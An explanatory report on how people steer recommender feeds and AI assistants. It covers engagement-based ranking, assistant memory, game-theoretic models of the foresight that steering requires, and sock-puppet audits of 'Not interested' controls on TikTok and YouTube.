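# Who can steer recommender systems and AI assistants, and whom those systems serve

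## What it means to steer an algorithm, and what it costs

A recommender system is software that picks what each person sees next on a service such as TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, and it adapts its picks to what that person did before. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also adapt to their users. Because these systems adapt, people can steer them, which means acting on them so that later output better fits their own interests.

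Suppose Ines and Rob install the same short-video app on the same day. Both like cooking videos, and both tend to watch sports-betting clips to the end and regret it. Ines has worked out that the app tracks what she watches, so she flicks past betting clips within a second, holds her thumb on the screen until "Not interested" appears, and searches for recipes when the feed drifts away from cooking. Rob thinks of the feed as something like television, where someone else decides what is on. After a month their feeds probably differ, although they wanted the same thing at the start.

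If the app serves Ines well only because she keeps working at it, whom does it serve? Should Rob have to learn what she knows, or should the company build an app that serves him about as well without the effort? Rob gets the default service, meaning how well the system serves someone who makes no effort to steer it. If the system serves some groups, such as older users or people with little free time, worse than others, the difference is a service gap.

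### From behaviour to a ranking

The companies describe their recommenders in much the same way. According to TikTok's introduction to the For You feed, the system first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. Models then estimate how likely the user is to finish each video, skip it, like it, share it or mark it "Not interested", and the system combines those estimates into one score. It sorts the videos by score and replaces some if too many in a row are similar, for instance because they use the same sound. In *Facebook Reels AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, Meta includes one more stage near the start, where a lightweight model cuts the pool to between 10 and 100 reels.

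When Twitter, now X, published its ranking code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described the simple formula at the centre of the code, which multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results.

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose a betting clip has a 70% chance that Rob finishes it, a 2% chance that he likes it and a 1% chance that he hides it. For a recipe, the figures are 30%, 10% and zero. With invented weights of 1 for finishing, 2 for liking and −10 for hiding, the betting clip scores 0.64 and the recipe 0.50. If the company raises the weight on likes from 2 to 5, the recipe scores 0.80 and the clip 0.70. Rob and Ines can shift the probabilities by what they do, but only the company can change the weights.

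Newer systems keep this aim but change the method. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code X released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but it replaces hand-made features with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models.

Some of the evidence behind the probabilities that shape Rob's default feed comes from other people. TikTok explains that if another user engaged with two videos that Rob also engaged with, the system may predict that he will engage with a third video from that user's history. The rest comes from his own record, even for predictions that sound like a safeguard. Meta predicts how likely a person is to ask for less of something, but the inputs it lists are mostly what the person recently liked, watched or shared, and how well the topic matches what they tend to watch. Rob watches betting clips to the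 end, so a prediction based on these inputs would probably be that he is unlikely to ask for fewer of them.

### Steering an assistant

People usually steer an assistant by telling it what they want. A prompt shapes the reply, and a correction ("shorter, and no bullet points") shapes the next one. Saved instructions last longer. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists profile preferences, project-specific instructions, and "styles", which govern only how Claude formats and delivers its answers.

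Memory is different because the user need not do anything on purpose. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, introduced in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a background process that curates memories from past chats, and the 2026 version relies on that process. It is meant to pick up explicit instructions, stated constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, so that someone who once mentioned living near San Francisco gets local suggestions. Claude similarly saves topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Its memory is on by default for individual plans, but leaves out subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in.

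This spares people a lot of repetition, but it shifts some of their work from telling the system things to checking what it remembers, which can be fiddly. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* instructs users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then clear it from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps if it appears there. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. The summary also doesn't show everything that ChatGPT may draw on, so a user who reads it carefully can still miss something.

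Feeds and assistants have also started to share data. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and ads on its platforms. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about tents may unknowingly steer which posts and ads they see on Instagram.

### Implicit and explicit signals

An implicit signal is behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, such as watching a video to the end. An explicit signal is a deliberate message, such as a like, a tap on "Not interested" or a written instruction. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to study TikTok, which starts making inferences from watch time before a new user has followed anyone. The paper quotes the company's advice that the best way to curate the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which is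 bad advice for Rob. The "Not interested" button is in the Share menu or behind a long press, where a user could easily miss it.

Implicit signals require no extra effort from users, and a platform collects them from everyone, but they are ambiguous. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a reader whose friend is awaiting tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the reader opens everything about the disease. The test results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the disease. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true, and a platform cannot reliably distinguish these cases from watch time alone.

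Explicit signals are clearer, but a platform still decides how much they count. When a user marks an Instagram post "Not Interested", the system removes that author's posts and "will attempt to demote" similar ones, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. Facebook has accepted requests in users' own words since October 2026. Meta combines these requests with the signals it already had, Trattner notes, so it is unclear what happens when a person asks for one thing and then watches another.

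The two kinds are harder to tell apart once people know that the system is recording them, since they may then skip a song to influence what it recommends. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with their own music player and 750 participants. Everyone first listened as they normally would, then received one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns for a second session. Those who were told that it mainly uses likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it mainly uses listening time. The researchers had also promised personal recommendations to only half the group, and that half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. This looks much more like people acting for their own benefit than like people obliging the experimenters.

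### Why engagement and interests come apart

Ines's effort would be pointless if she always wanted whatever held her attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the standard account of why people often don't. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be safe, but the host sees only a nearly empty bowl, whether it held chips or salad.

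In the model, a person has two decision-makers. An impulsive part ("system 1") reacts to the current item, while a reflective part ("system 2") looks ahead and has a sense of how much is enough. Content has three properties. Its value, $\bar v$, is what the reflective part gets from an average item, and is compared with $W$, the value of spending that time on something else. Its span depends on $q$, the probability after each item that the reflective part still wants more. Its "moreishness", $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive part. When an item does, the person goes straight to the next one before the reflective part can intervene.

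A session then has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. Then the reflective part has had enough, but the person stays for as long as the impulsive part keeps biting, on average another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which wastes $W$. Expected benefit $S$ and expected session length $T$ are therefore

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

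provided the first is positive. If it is negative, the person stays away altogether.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), Rob watches 10 clips and gains 5. If $p$ rises to 0.8, he watches 14 clips and gains 1. If $p$ stays at zero and the span lengthens until he wants 14 clips, he gains 7. The company sees a 14-clip session in both cases. If it keeps raising $p$, sessions peak at 15 clips, where Rob's gain reaches zero, and beyond that point he deletes the app.

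Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company in their model wants to make users happy and only lacks the data to know how. Engagement can mislead even when impulse plays little part. Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a short summary of the paper with the same title, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. A string of confusing videos keeps the person watching far longer than one clear video that solves the problem in a few minutes, but serves them worse.

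The model defines the reflective part's preferences as the real ones, which is open to dispute. Many people would say that half an hour of nonsense was just what they wanted. The paper partly allows for this with an example in which the content that leaves people wanting more is also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The model doesn't require the reflective part to prefer documentaries. "Considered interests" means whatever that part wants on reflection, and a person whose behaviour departs from it has inconsistent preferences.

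### The four parts of steering cost

In that model Rob can stay or leave, but he cannot change what he is shown next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who can. The user's reflective part decides whether to engage with each item, the impulsive part decides for how long, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the user as it goes. This lets the user steer the algorithm, but steering places a burden on them.

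Steering an algorithm also requires learning how the system works. Ines had to discover that a long press opens a menu. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) ran design workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or PTSD. The participants built theories of cause and effect to explain their feeds, but they could not clearly connect what they did with what the feed then showed them, or with how they felt afterwards. Most used one of these platforms every day. The group is too small to show how common this problem is, but the findings suggest that people gain little algorithmic literacy (knowing that an algorithm selects content, how it does so, and how to influence it) from daily use.

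Steering an algorithm also takes work. *Bonsai* (2025) presents a tool that lets people build their own social media feeds by describing them in plain language. Participants found it easy to start a feed but harder to maintain it, and they disagreed about whether the upkeep was worth it. Four put in a lot of effort and found it worthwhile, while five made minimal edits and settled for a feed that was good enough.

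Steering also takes attention, which is easy to overlook because each act of steering is so small. Shirali gives the example of a person who puts on calm music while working. Autoplay may drift towards a singer whom this person loves and finds distracting. Skipping the song takes a second, but to know when to skip, the person has to listen to the music when they wanted to think about something else.

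The last part is the enjoyment a person gives up to send a signal. Some participants in Cen and colleagues' survey ignore content they like because they expect a flood of it otherwise. In Shirali's model, if a tempting item is worth $r$ to a user who engages with it with probability $f$, the user loses $(1-f)\,r$ on average each time the item appears. Someone who turns down three out of four clips worth 2 each gives up an average of 1.5 per clip. Because this loss comes before the feed improves, steering is worthwhile only for people who look further ahead than a threshold called the critical horizon.

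These parts trade off against each other. Shirali shows that a small button for signalling disinterest, even one that is slightly annoying to press, lets users reveal what they want while refusing less of what they enjoy. They do a little more work but lose less enjoyment. The button helps only people who know about it, so a company that hides it in a menu makes steering easier for Ines but not for Rob.

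### What "served" means

An app can be said to have "served" Rob in three senses. The first is engagement, such as the hour a day he spends on it, and the chips example shows what is wrong with that measure. The second is stated satisfaction, such as the four stars out of five he might give the app if asked. This is better evidence, but Rob can only judge the feed he has seen, which doesn't include the one Ines built. The third is how well the output fits his considered interests, and this is what "served" means from here on.

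It is also the hardest of the three to measure. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) relied on interviews of about an hour. Young adults chose one of three fictional personas, described an ideal social media space for that persona, built a matching news feed from a fixed inventory, and then compared it with a feed designed to maximise engagement. This method captures reflection in a way that watch time cannot. But the participants were curating for a persona, and people may be more high-minded on someone else's behalf than on their own.

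To find out whether Rob has a complaint, and against whom, an investigator first has to model how much foresight steering demands of him. The next step is to test whether the controls work, usually with artificial accounts, because if they don't, Ines is wasting her time too. The investigator can then measure which users have the knowledge, time and self-control to steer, and trace whose interests the system's output ends up fitting. There isn't much point in arguing over whether users or the developer should bear the burden of steering until this is done. If the developer should, design changes or legal duties have to shift the burden, and someone has to check that it shifted, since a company can answer a complaint like Rob's with a new page of settings that gives him more to do.

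## Calculating how much foresight steering requires

Shirali, who presented the model of the steering user at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, calculated the critical horizon as a number of steps. A person with ordinary tastes can fail to look that many steps ahead.

### The pieces of the model

Shirali's listener wants calm music while working but loves a certain singer. Item $a$ is the singer's songs, and item $b$ is the calm music. Item $a$ is tempting, meaning that everyone who starts on it stays longer, but $b$ is more rewarding for this listener at this hour. Other people open the app to hear the singer, and for them $a$ is both more tempting and more rewarding. We can call the two groups the calm listeners and the fans. A "type" in the model is what someone wants from a session, so one person can be a calm listener at ten in the morning and a fan in the evening.

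At each step the app offers an item, and the user engages or refuses. An engagement counts as one step however long it lasts, even if autoplay plays eight songs in a row. The algorithm records only whether the user engaged, updates its estimate of the user's type by Bayes' rule, and picks the next item.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The user's type | Calm listener or fan |
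| $\lambda_\theta$ | Probability that the algorithm gives to type $\theta$, starting from that type's share of users | Varies |
| $r_\theta(s)$ | Reward to the reflective part from engaging with item $s$ | For calm listeners, $r(a)=0.9$ and $r(b)=1$ |
| $1/\alpha_\theta(s)$ | Expected length of an engagement with $s$ | 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ |
| $f_\theta(s)$ | Probability that the user engages when $s$ appears | The user's choice |
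| $\gamma$ | Weight that the user gives the next step relative to the current one, below 1 | Varies |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | The user's effective horizon, in steps | 4, 8 or 12 |
| $\gamma_A$ | The algorithm's counterpart of $\gamma$ | 0.9 |
| $c$ | Cost of pressing a "not interested" button | 0.05 |

The values are invented, here and in every calculation below. Shirali's paper is pure theory and contains no data.

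Users move first. Each type commits to a pattern of engagement $f$, and the algorithm responds with whatever brings it the most engagement over time. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Shirali reasons that a company with so much data effectively knows how each type behaves, so users can be treated as moving first even though the company wrote its code before anyone opened the app. Committing first also gives users some power. If calm listeners reliably refuse the singer, an algorithm that maximises engagement does best by not offering them the singer.

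The same structure fits some assistants. Shirali describes a chatbot that charges per call and can work in several modes. A student may benefit from a long conversation, but an engineer who wants a quick answer does not. A therapy chatbot that mostly affirms its client may prolong the conversation while delaying progress.

### How the algorithm picks an item

An algorithm that knows a listener is calm may still not play calm music. In the example, $a$ holds attention twice as long as $b$, so a calm listener who accepts the singer more than half the time still engages more with the singer than with $b$. Calm listeners make $b$ the better choice only if they keep $f(a)$ below $\alpha(a)/\alpha(b)$, which is 0.5 here.

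Usually the algorithm doesn't know the type. Shirali proves that its best response is then a linear classifier, which is a weighted vote among the types. Write $e_\theta(s)$ for the engagement that the algorithm can expect from offering $s$ once to type $\theta$, which is $f_\theta(s)$ times the expected length $1/\alpha_\theta(s)$. The algorithm offers $a$ whenever $\sum_\theta \lambda_\theta h_\theta \ge 0$, where

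$$h_\theta = \bigl(e_\theta(a) - e_\theta(b)\bigr) \cdot \frac{1-\gamma_A}{(1-\gamma_A f_\theta(a))(1-\gamma_A f_\theta(b))}.$$

The bracketed difference at the front is how much more engagement $a$ brings from that type than $b$ does. The fraction reflects how long a wrong choice would last.

The votes can have very unequal weights. With $\gamma_A = 0.9$, a calm listener who refuses every song by the singer has $h = -1$, while a fan who accepts everything has $h = +10$. Calm listeners would have to outnumber such fans by more than ten to one before the app opened with calm music. If the app opens with the singer and the person refuses, the algorithm loses one step of engagement but identifies the person's type. If it opens with calm music, everybody accepts, so the algorithm learns nothing and forgoes the fans' extra engagement at every later step. Because trying the tempting item first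 loses so little engagement, the app can open with it by default even when most users would rather it didn't.

A type with enough weight can steer regardless of its foresight, so foresight matters only to types that the rest of the population outweighs. A type has enough weight when $\lambda_\theta \ge \alpha_\theta(b)\, m_\theta$, where the margin $m_\theta$ is the sum of $\lambda h$ over all the other types. The algorithm then predicts refusals from the start and offers $b$ first, so nobody has to refuse anything.

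### The critical horizon

An outnumbered calm listener meets the singer first and can accept or refuse. Accepting earns 0.9 at every step. Refusing earns nothing at the first step, but it reveals the listener's type, and from then on the app plays calm music worth 1. A reward of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total to someone who discounts by $\gamma$, which is simply the effective horizon; write it as $\tau$. Accepting is then worth $0.9\tau$ and refusing is worth $\tau - 1$. Refusing wins only if $\tau$ is above 10. In general, the user steers if

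$$\tau > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

Refusing only some of the time is never better than both of these options, because it only delays the algorithm's learning. Shirali shows that the threshold is the same if the first item comes up at random.

People can have short horizons without being impulsive. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) interpret the discount factor as either a bias towards the present or uncertainty about whether the person will take part in later rounds. Someone with five free minutes on a bus, for example, might have as short a horizon as an impulsive person.

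The threshold depends only on the two rewards, and it rises as they get closer. If the singer is worth 0.5, the threshold is 2 steps. If the singer is worth 0.99, it is 100 steps, although a person who never steers then loses only about 1% of the available reward. So a long critical horizon means that steering is hard to justify at the time, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a person suffers without it.

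At the other extreme, suppose that $a$ is worth nothing on reflection. The threshold then falls to one step, so anyone who cares at all about the next item refuses $a$. Rob regrets watching his betting clips, but if they are worthless to him, lack of foresight cannot explain why he keeps watching. He may not know that refusing would change the feed, or a clip may start and capture his attention before his reflective part can decide whether to watch. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive part reacts first, whereas in Shirali's, the reflective part decides at every step whether to begin. Shirali's assumption seems to give the reflective part too much control for a feed that plays automatically.

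To measure what short-sightedness costs, Shirali drops the discounting and compares a user's total reward with what a perfectly patient user of the same type would have collected. Over 100 steps the listener who refuses once collects 99 and the one who always accepts collects 90. Over 1,000 steps the totals are 999 and 900. The first listener pays once, while the second goes on losing for as long as they use the app. (Readers who check the paper's proof of this result will find the labels $a$ and $b$ swapped; the result itself stands.)

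### What a "not interested" button changes

Now add a button that costs 0.05 to press, in effort or annoyance. The best way to use it, Shirali shows, is to press it when the singer comes on while still accepting the singer just under half the time. The first step then brings $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.05 = 0.4$ instead of nothing, and calm music follows as before. Steering is now worth $\tau - 0.6$, which beats $0.9\tau$ once $\tau$ is above 6. The general threshold is

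$$\tau > \frac{r(b) - r(a)\,\dfrac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)} + c}{r(b)-r(a)}.$$

The results below compare three calm listeners who are all outnumbered and differ only in foresight. These results are calculated from the model and don't describe real users.

| Effective horizon | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Value of using the button | Best choice without the button | Best choice with it |
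|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Accept | Accept |
| 8 steps | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 | Accept | Use the button |
| 12 steps | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.4 | Refuse | Use the button |

Only the middle listener gains much from the button. Over 100 steps, without discounting, the three listeners collect 90, 90 and 99 without the button, and 90, 99.4 and 99.4 with it. The average rises from 93 to about 96.3, but the gap between the least and most foresighted listeners grows slightly, from 9 to 9.4. The gap would remain even if listeners lost nothing by pressing the button, because the threshold would still be 5.5 steps and the first listener looks only 4 ahead.

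Even a button that takes no effort to press leaves this burden because, in the model, pressing it only reveals to the algorithm who the user is. The algorithm still maximises engagement, and if a calm listener pressed the button and then played every song by the singer, the singer would bring in more engagement than calm music. The listener therefore has to keep refusing about half of what they enjoy until the feed changes. If the company obeyed the button instead, one press would bring calm music from the next step on, whatever the listener did with the current song. Steering would then be worthwhile for anyone with a horizon above 1.5 steps, including the listener for whom Shirali's button is not enough. This variation is outside Shirali's model, but it suggests that how a company responds to a press can matter more than how easy the button is to press.

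The button also helps less as the tempting item gets more tempting. If $a$ holds attention five times as long as $b$, the threshold with the button is 8.7 steps, and at ten times it is 9.6. Users must refuse a larger share of $a$ before $b$ becomes the better choice for the algorithm, so the button preserves less of their enjoyment. Shirali's result holds only while $c$ is below $r(a)\,\alpha(a)/\alpha(b)$, a limit reached in this example when $a$ holds attention 18 times as long as $b$. Beyond that, plain refusal is better than pressing the button, and the threshold returns to 10 steps.

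### What happens when the assumptions change

Shirali gives every user the same $\gamma$ but notes that the analysis extends to users who differ. Users who differ in foresight affect one another. A calm listener who is too short-sighted to refuse accepts everything, and so counts as $+10$ in the algorithm's vote, as a fan does. People too short-sighted to steer therefore help to set a default that suits neither them nor the more patient people who share their tastes. The model also treats everyone of a given type as a single player who can change the type's whole pattern of behaviour, which gives that player an influence over the algorithm's expectations that a lone user does not have.

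Full information is a stronger assumption. The algorithm in the model knows how each type behaves, so one refusal is enough to identify a user's type. If it took several refusals in a row, with the same rewards and no button, the threshold would rise from 10 steps to about 19 for two refusals and about 48 for five. Haghtalab and colleagues reach a related result from the learner's perspective. They study learners, such as a seller setting prices, whom far-sighted people might mislead, and they recommend responding slowly as a defence. If the learner sees each action $D$ steps late, a person who discounts by $\gamma$ will never sacrifice more than $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ at any one step. For someone with a horizon of 12 and a delay of 30 steps, that limit is 0.88, so they would never refuse a song worth 0.9. A company that updates its feed slowly, for whatever reason, therefore removes much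 of the incentive to steer it.

The model also assumes that users have full information, meaning that they know what each item is worth to them and how the algorithm will respond. Ines roughly fits that description, but Rob thinks of his feed as something like television, so how far ahead he plans doesn't matter until he learns that he can steer it.

With only two kinds of item, refusing the singer can only point the system to the other kind. In a real catalogue, it might lead to another singer, a podcast or an advert for headphones, and the user might have to refuse several of those too. The two-item threshold is therefore probably an underestimate, though letting people name what they want would avoid the problem.

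Shirali also assumes that interests stay fixed during a session, whereas *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions that change. In that model, a person who starts out firmly against something but clicks on every recommended article in favour of it ends up with an opinion between their original one and the one the platform promotes. A person who gradually uses the platform less drifts back to their original opinion. If tastes behave the same way, steering requires more foresight the longer a listener delays it. If the singer's value to the calm listener rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the critical horizon doubles to 20 steps. If it passes 1, the listener has become a fan, and the model shows no loss.

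The people who make the content may also respond to steering. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations and can put effort into quality, which users like, or into easier tricks, which users dislike but which raise engagement. Users skip anything whose tricks outweigh its quality, so a creator who adds tricks has to add quality as well. In equilibrium, better content therefore tends to contain more tricks, and the researchers found the same correlation in a Twitter dataset. For Shirali's listener, $b$ may not stay calm, because once enough people steer towards calm music, its makers have a reason to give it hooks. The paper also shows that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random from whatever they would be willing to consume, and can produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

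Real feeds also depend directly on what similar users engaged with, whereas in Shirali's model other people matter only through the algorithm's starting estimate. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), published some months earlier, notes that the game-theoretic models of self-interested users then available could not account for such effects. It builds one in which a group deliberately engages with content that the system suppresses. Such a group might bring about a change that would be too burdensome for any outnumbered individual to achieve alone.

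Despite these limitations, Shirali's work still explains how people with identical tastes, using identical software, can end up with very different feeds because some look further ahead, and how a button meant to help can do nothing for the worst-served of them. Shirali did not measure any actual users, so whether older users, shift workers or teenagers look less far ahead remains to be tested.

### When steering also helps the company

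In Shirali's example, the company loses when a calm listener steers successfully, because engagement per step falls from 2 to 1. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes other cases, in which both sides gain. In its model, the platform first commits to an algorithm, and each user then chooses how to behave, knowing how that algorithm works.

The main example is a film service that sorts people into three kinds: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. The service gains 1 from every click. The user gains 1 from clicking on a film they like and loses 1 from clicking on a film they dislike. Suppose a user likes 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as someone who clicks on anything, shows her equal amounts of both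 genres, and gets 45 clicks per 100 films. If she ignores the comedies she likes, the service classifies her as someone who clicks only on horror, fills 99% of her feed with it, and gets about 79 clicks, and she gains as much from the change as the service does.

Cen and colleagues prove that, for a given algorithm, steering never lowers the platform's payoff when the user's payoff is identical to it. The same holds when the two payoffs are equal in size but can differ in sign from item to item, as they do here. Shirali's listener meets neither condition, because the singer brings the company twice as much engagement as calm music but brings the listener slightly less reward.

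Even when steering raises clicks, it makes the company's data misleading. The service now has a record of a woman who never clicks on comedies. Suppose it considers demoting toxic films, including many of the horror films she watches. Based on its records, it would predict that her clicks will fall, but she might switch to the comedies she had been avoiding, and her clicks could rise. Cen and colleagues show that such predictions can be badly wrong even when the change to the algorithm is tiny and the company's models of its users are nearly complete. When users click on what they like, the predictions can be as accurate as the company's models allow.

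Better models of users can also backfire. The horror lover needs a service that models her as someone simpler than she is. If engineers add a user model that fits her behaviour more closely but leads to a worse feed, she has to distort her behaviour further to get what she wants, and the company may get fewer clicks than before. Switching to signals that people supposedly give off without thinking, such as how long they pause on a post, doesn't help for long, because users who find out will start to manage those too.

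The two theories make different assumptions about patience. Cen and colleagues assume that people care about the feed they will eventually get, with no discount for waiting, and that the effort of behaving unnaturally holds them back. Such users have no critical horizon, so a slow algorithm doesn't discourage them, as it would in Shirali's model. An experiment that varied how quickly a feed responds, and counted how many people chose to steer, could help show which theory is more accurate. If the results supported Cen and colleagues, differences in knowledge and effort would matter more than differences in patience. Cen and colleagues' later experiment with a music player tested whether people steer at all.

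Cen and colleagues argue that companies have their own reason to make steering unnecessary, because it damages data. They call a platform $\kappa$-trustworthy if users gain nothing by steering and a user who just picks whatever is best at each moment gets a long-run payoff of at least $\kappa$. The second condition is needed because a feed made up entirely of videos that everyone hates would meet the first.

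They concede that some companies will lack this motive, for instance where users are unlikely to leave. A company in the position Shirali describes has another reason not to change anything, because a calm listener who never starts refusing brings in twice as much engagement as one who does.

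## Testing whether the controls change what people are shown

All of these models are based on the assumption that the system responds when someone steers it. If pressing "Not interested" has no effect, Rob is no worse off for not knowing about the button. Unequal skill at steering matters only where steering works, and researchers can test this without the company's help.

### The controls on offer

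The newest controls let people type what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page called "Your Algorithm", which launched for Reels in the United States in December 2025. By June 2026 it covered Reels, Explore and the main feed worldwide, though only in English. The page lists the topics Instagram has inferred for a user, who can ask for more or less of each or type in new ones. A label such as "From Running" marks a post from one of those topics.

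Facebook's version, launched in October 2026, adds a chatbot prompt. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta put the new tools in the three-dot menu on every post, which is easier to find than TikTok's long press. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt "within the same session", which is specific enough for an outsider to check.

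Meta and TikTok still offer the older controls. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists options to hide posts containing chosen words, limit political or sensitive content, and switch to a chronological feed of followed accounts. TikTok has keyword filters, "Not Interested", and a way to refresh the whole feed.

Some of these controls expire. Meta lets people snooze suggested posts for 30 days at a time. On Threads, a request that begins "Dear Algo" lasts three days and has to be a public post, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, so a person who wants to see less about betting has to say so publicly. Nothing on Meta's list lets users keep personalised recommendations while telling the system to disregard what they watch. Such a setting would help Rob, because he can ask for less betting only if he thinks of it, and then has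 to do the same for the next thing he can't resist.

A button can also have little effect. Meta (2022) explained that its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons produced a few orders of magnitude less data than interactions such as likes, and that many people used them only occasionally. Some users liked a post and then asked to see less of it. An engineer could reasonably struggle to decide how much weight to give such a signal, and users can't see what the engineer decided.

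### An audit, step by step

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what a platform shows those accounts. The TikTok audit that Kaplan and colleagues published in May 2026 is a good example. It covered cooking, fitness and Rob's topic.

The researchers created 90 new accounts, six for each of 15 runs. To start each account without any history, they reset the device's advertising ID, skipped TikTok's question about interests and denied it access to contacts. They ran the Android app on simulated phones because about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, whereas earlier audits had mostly used its website.

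Next they gave an account a viewing history. The account searched for a topic, watched the first 25 results, then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, classified each video as on or off topic from its text. Its labels matched those of human raters at least about 94% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of cooking videos, so the cooking figures are probably a little low.

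To isolate the effect of a control, an auditor needs to compare an account that uses it with one that has the same history but doesn't. Two people scrolling separately would see different videos, so their histories would differ. Kaplan and colleagues instead recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. In a test with cooking videos, four accounts cloned this way got about as many as the original, and all five got far more than accounts with no history.

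Each clone then used one strategy for 200 videos. Some skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the last step, half of the clones went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos while their twins carried on as before. If the clones that went back saw significantly more of the topic than their twins, the researchers called it a relapse.

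### The results on TikTok

Both methods worked in a preliminary test on cooking, which used two accounts for each treatment. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account that had never shown interest in cooking.

Of the 400 videos shown across the two accounts, 4.75% is 19, so each account pressed the button about ten times. Each skipping account flicked past about 32 cooking videos and still ended up with more of them. Ten presses is little work for someone who knows about the button.

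The accounts that used the button had also watched the videos first. In Shirali's model, pressing the button after watching would fail, but TikTok's system seems to give the button some weight of its own. This is good news for people like Rob, who may be unable to resist a clip but could still press a button when it ends.

The main experiment had five runs per topic.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
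|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after the account showed interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs with a relapse after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Relapse occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Betting came back least often, possibly because TikTok has less of it, so the accounts had fewer chances to start watching it again. With five runs per topic, though, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

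A relapse isn't obviously a fault. The accounts that relapsed had gone back to watching everything on the topic, and a person who does that may have changed their mind or may only have had a brief lapse. TikTok can't tell which from watch time, and in a third of the runs, 200 videos' worth of explicit requests did not stop the topic from returning. The audit didn't test how the feed responds to a single lapse, which is what many people trying to give something up would most want to know.

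### The same button on YouTube

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a similar test from August 2022, which 139 of 140 accounts completed. Each account played 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the US political left or the US political right), then repeated a single action 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before and after, and separately surveyed American adults who use YouTube about which buttons they knew.

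| Repeated action | Average change in unwanted homepage videos | Topics with a significant fall | Users aware of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% | 4 of 4 | 56% |
| Delete a video from the watch history | −77% | 3 of 4 | 51% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 4 of 4 | 35% |
| Dislike a video already watched | −45% | 2 of 4 | 94% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% | 2 of 4 | |
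| Dislike a recommended video | −30% | 2 of 4 | 94% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% | 0 of 4 | |

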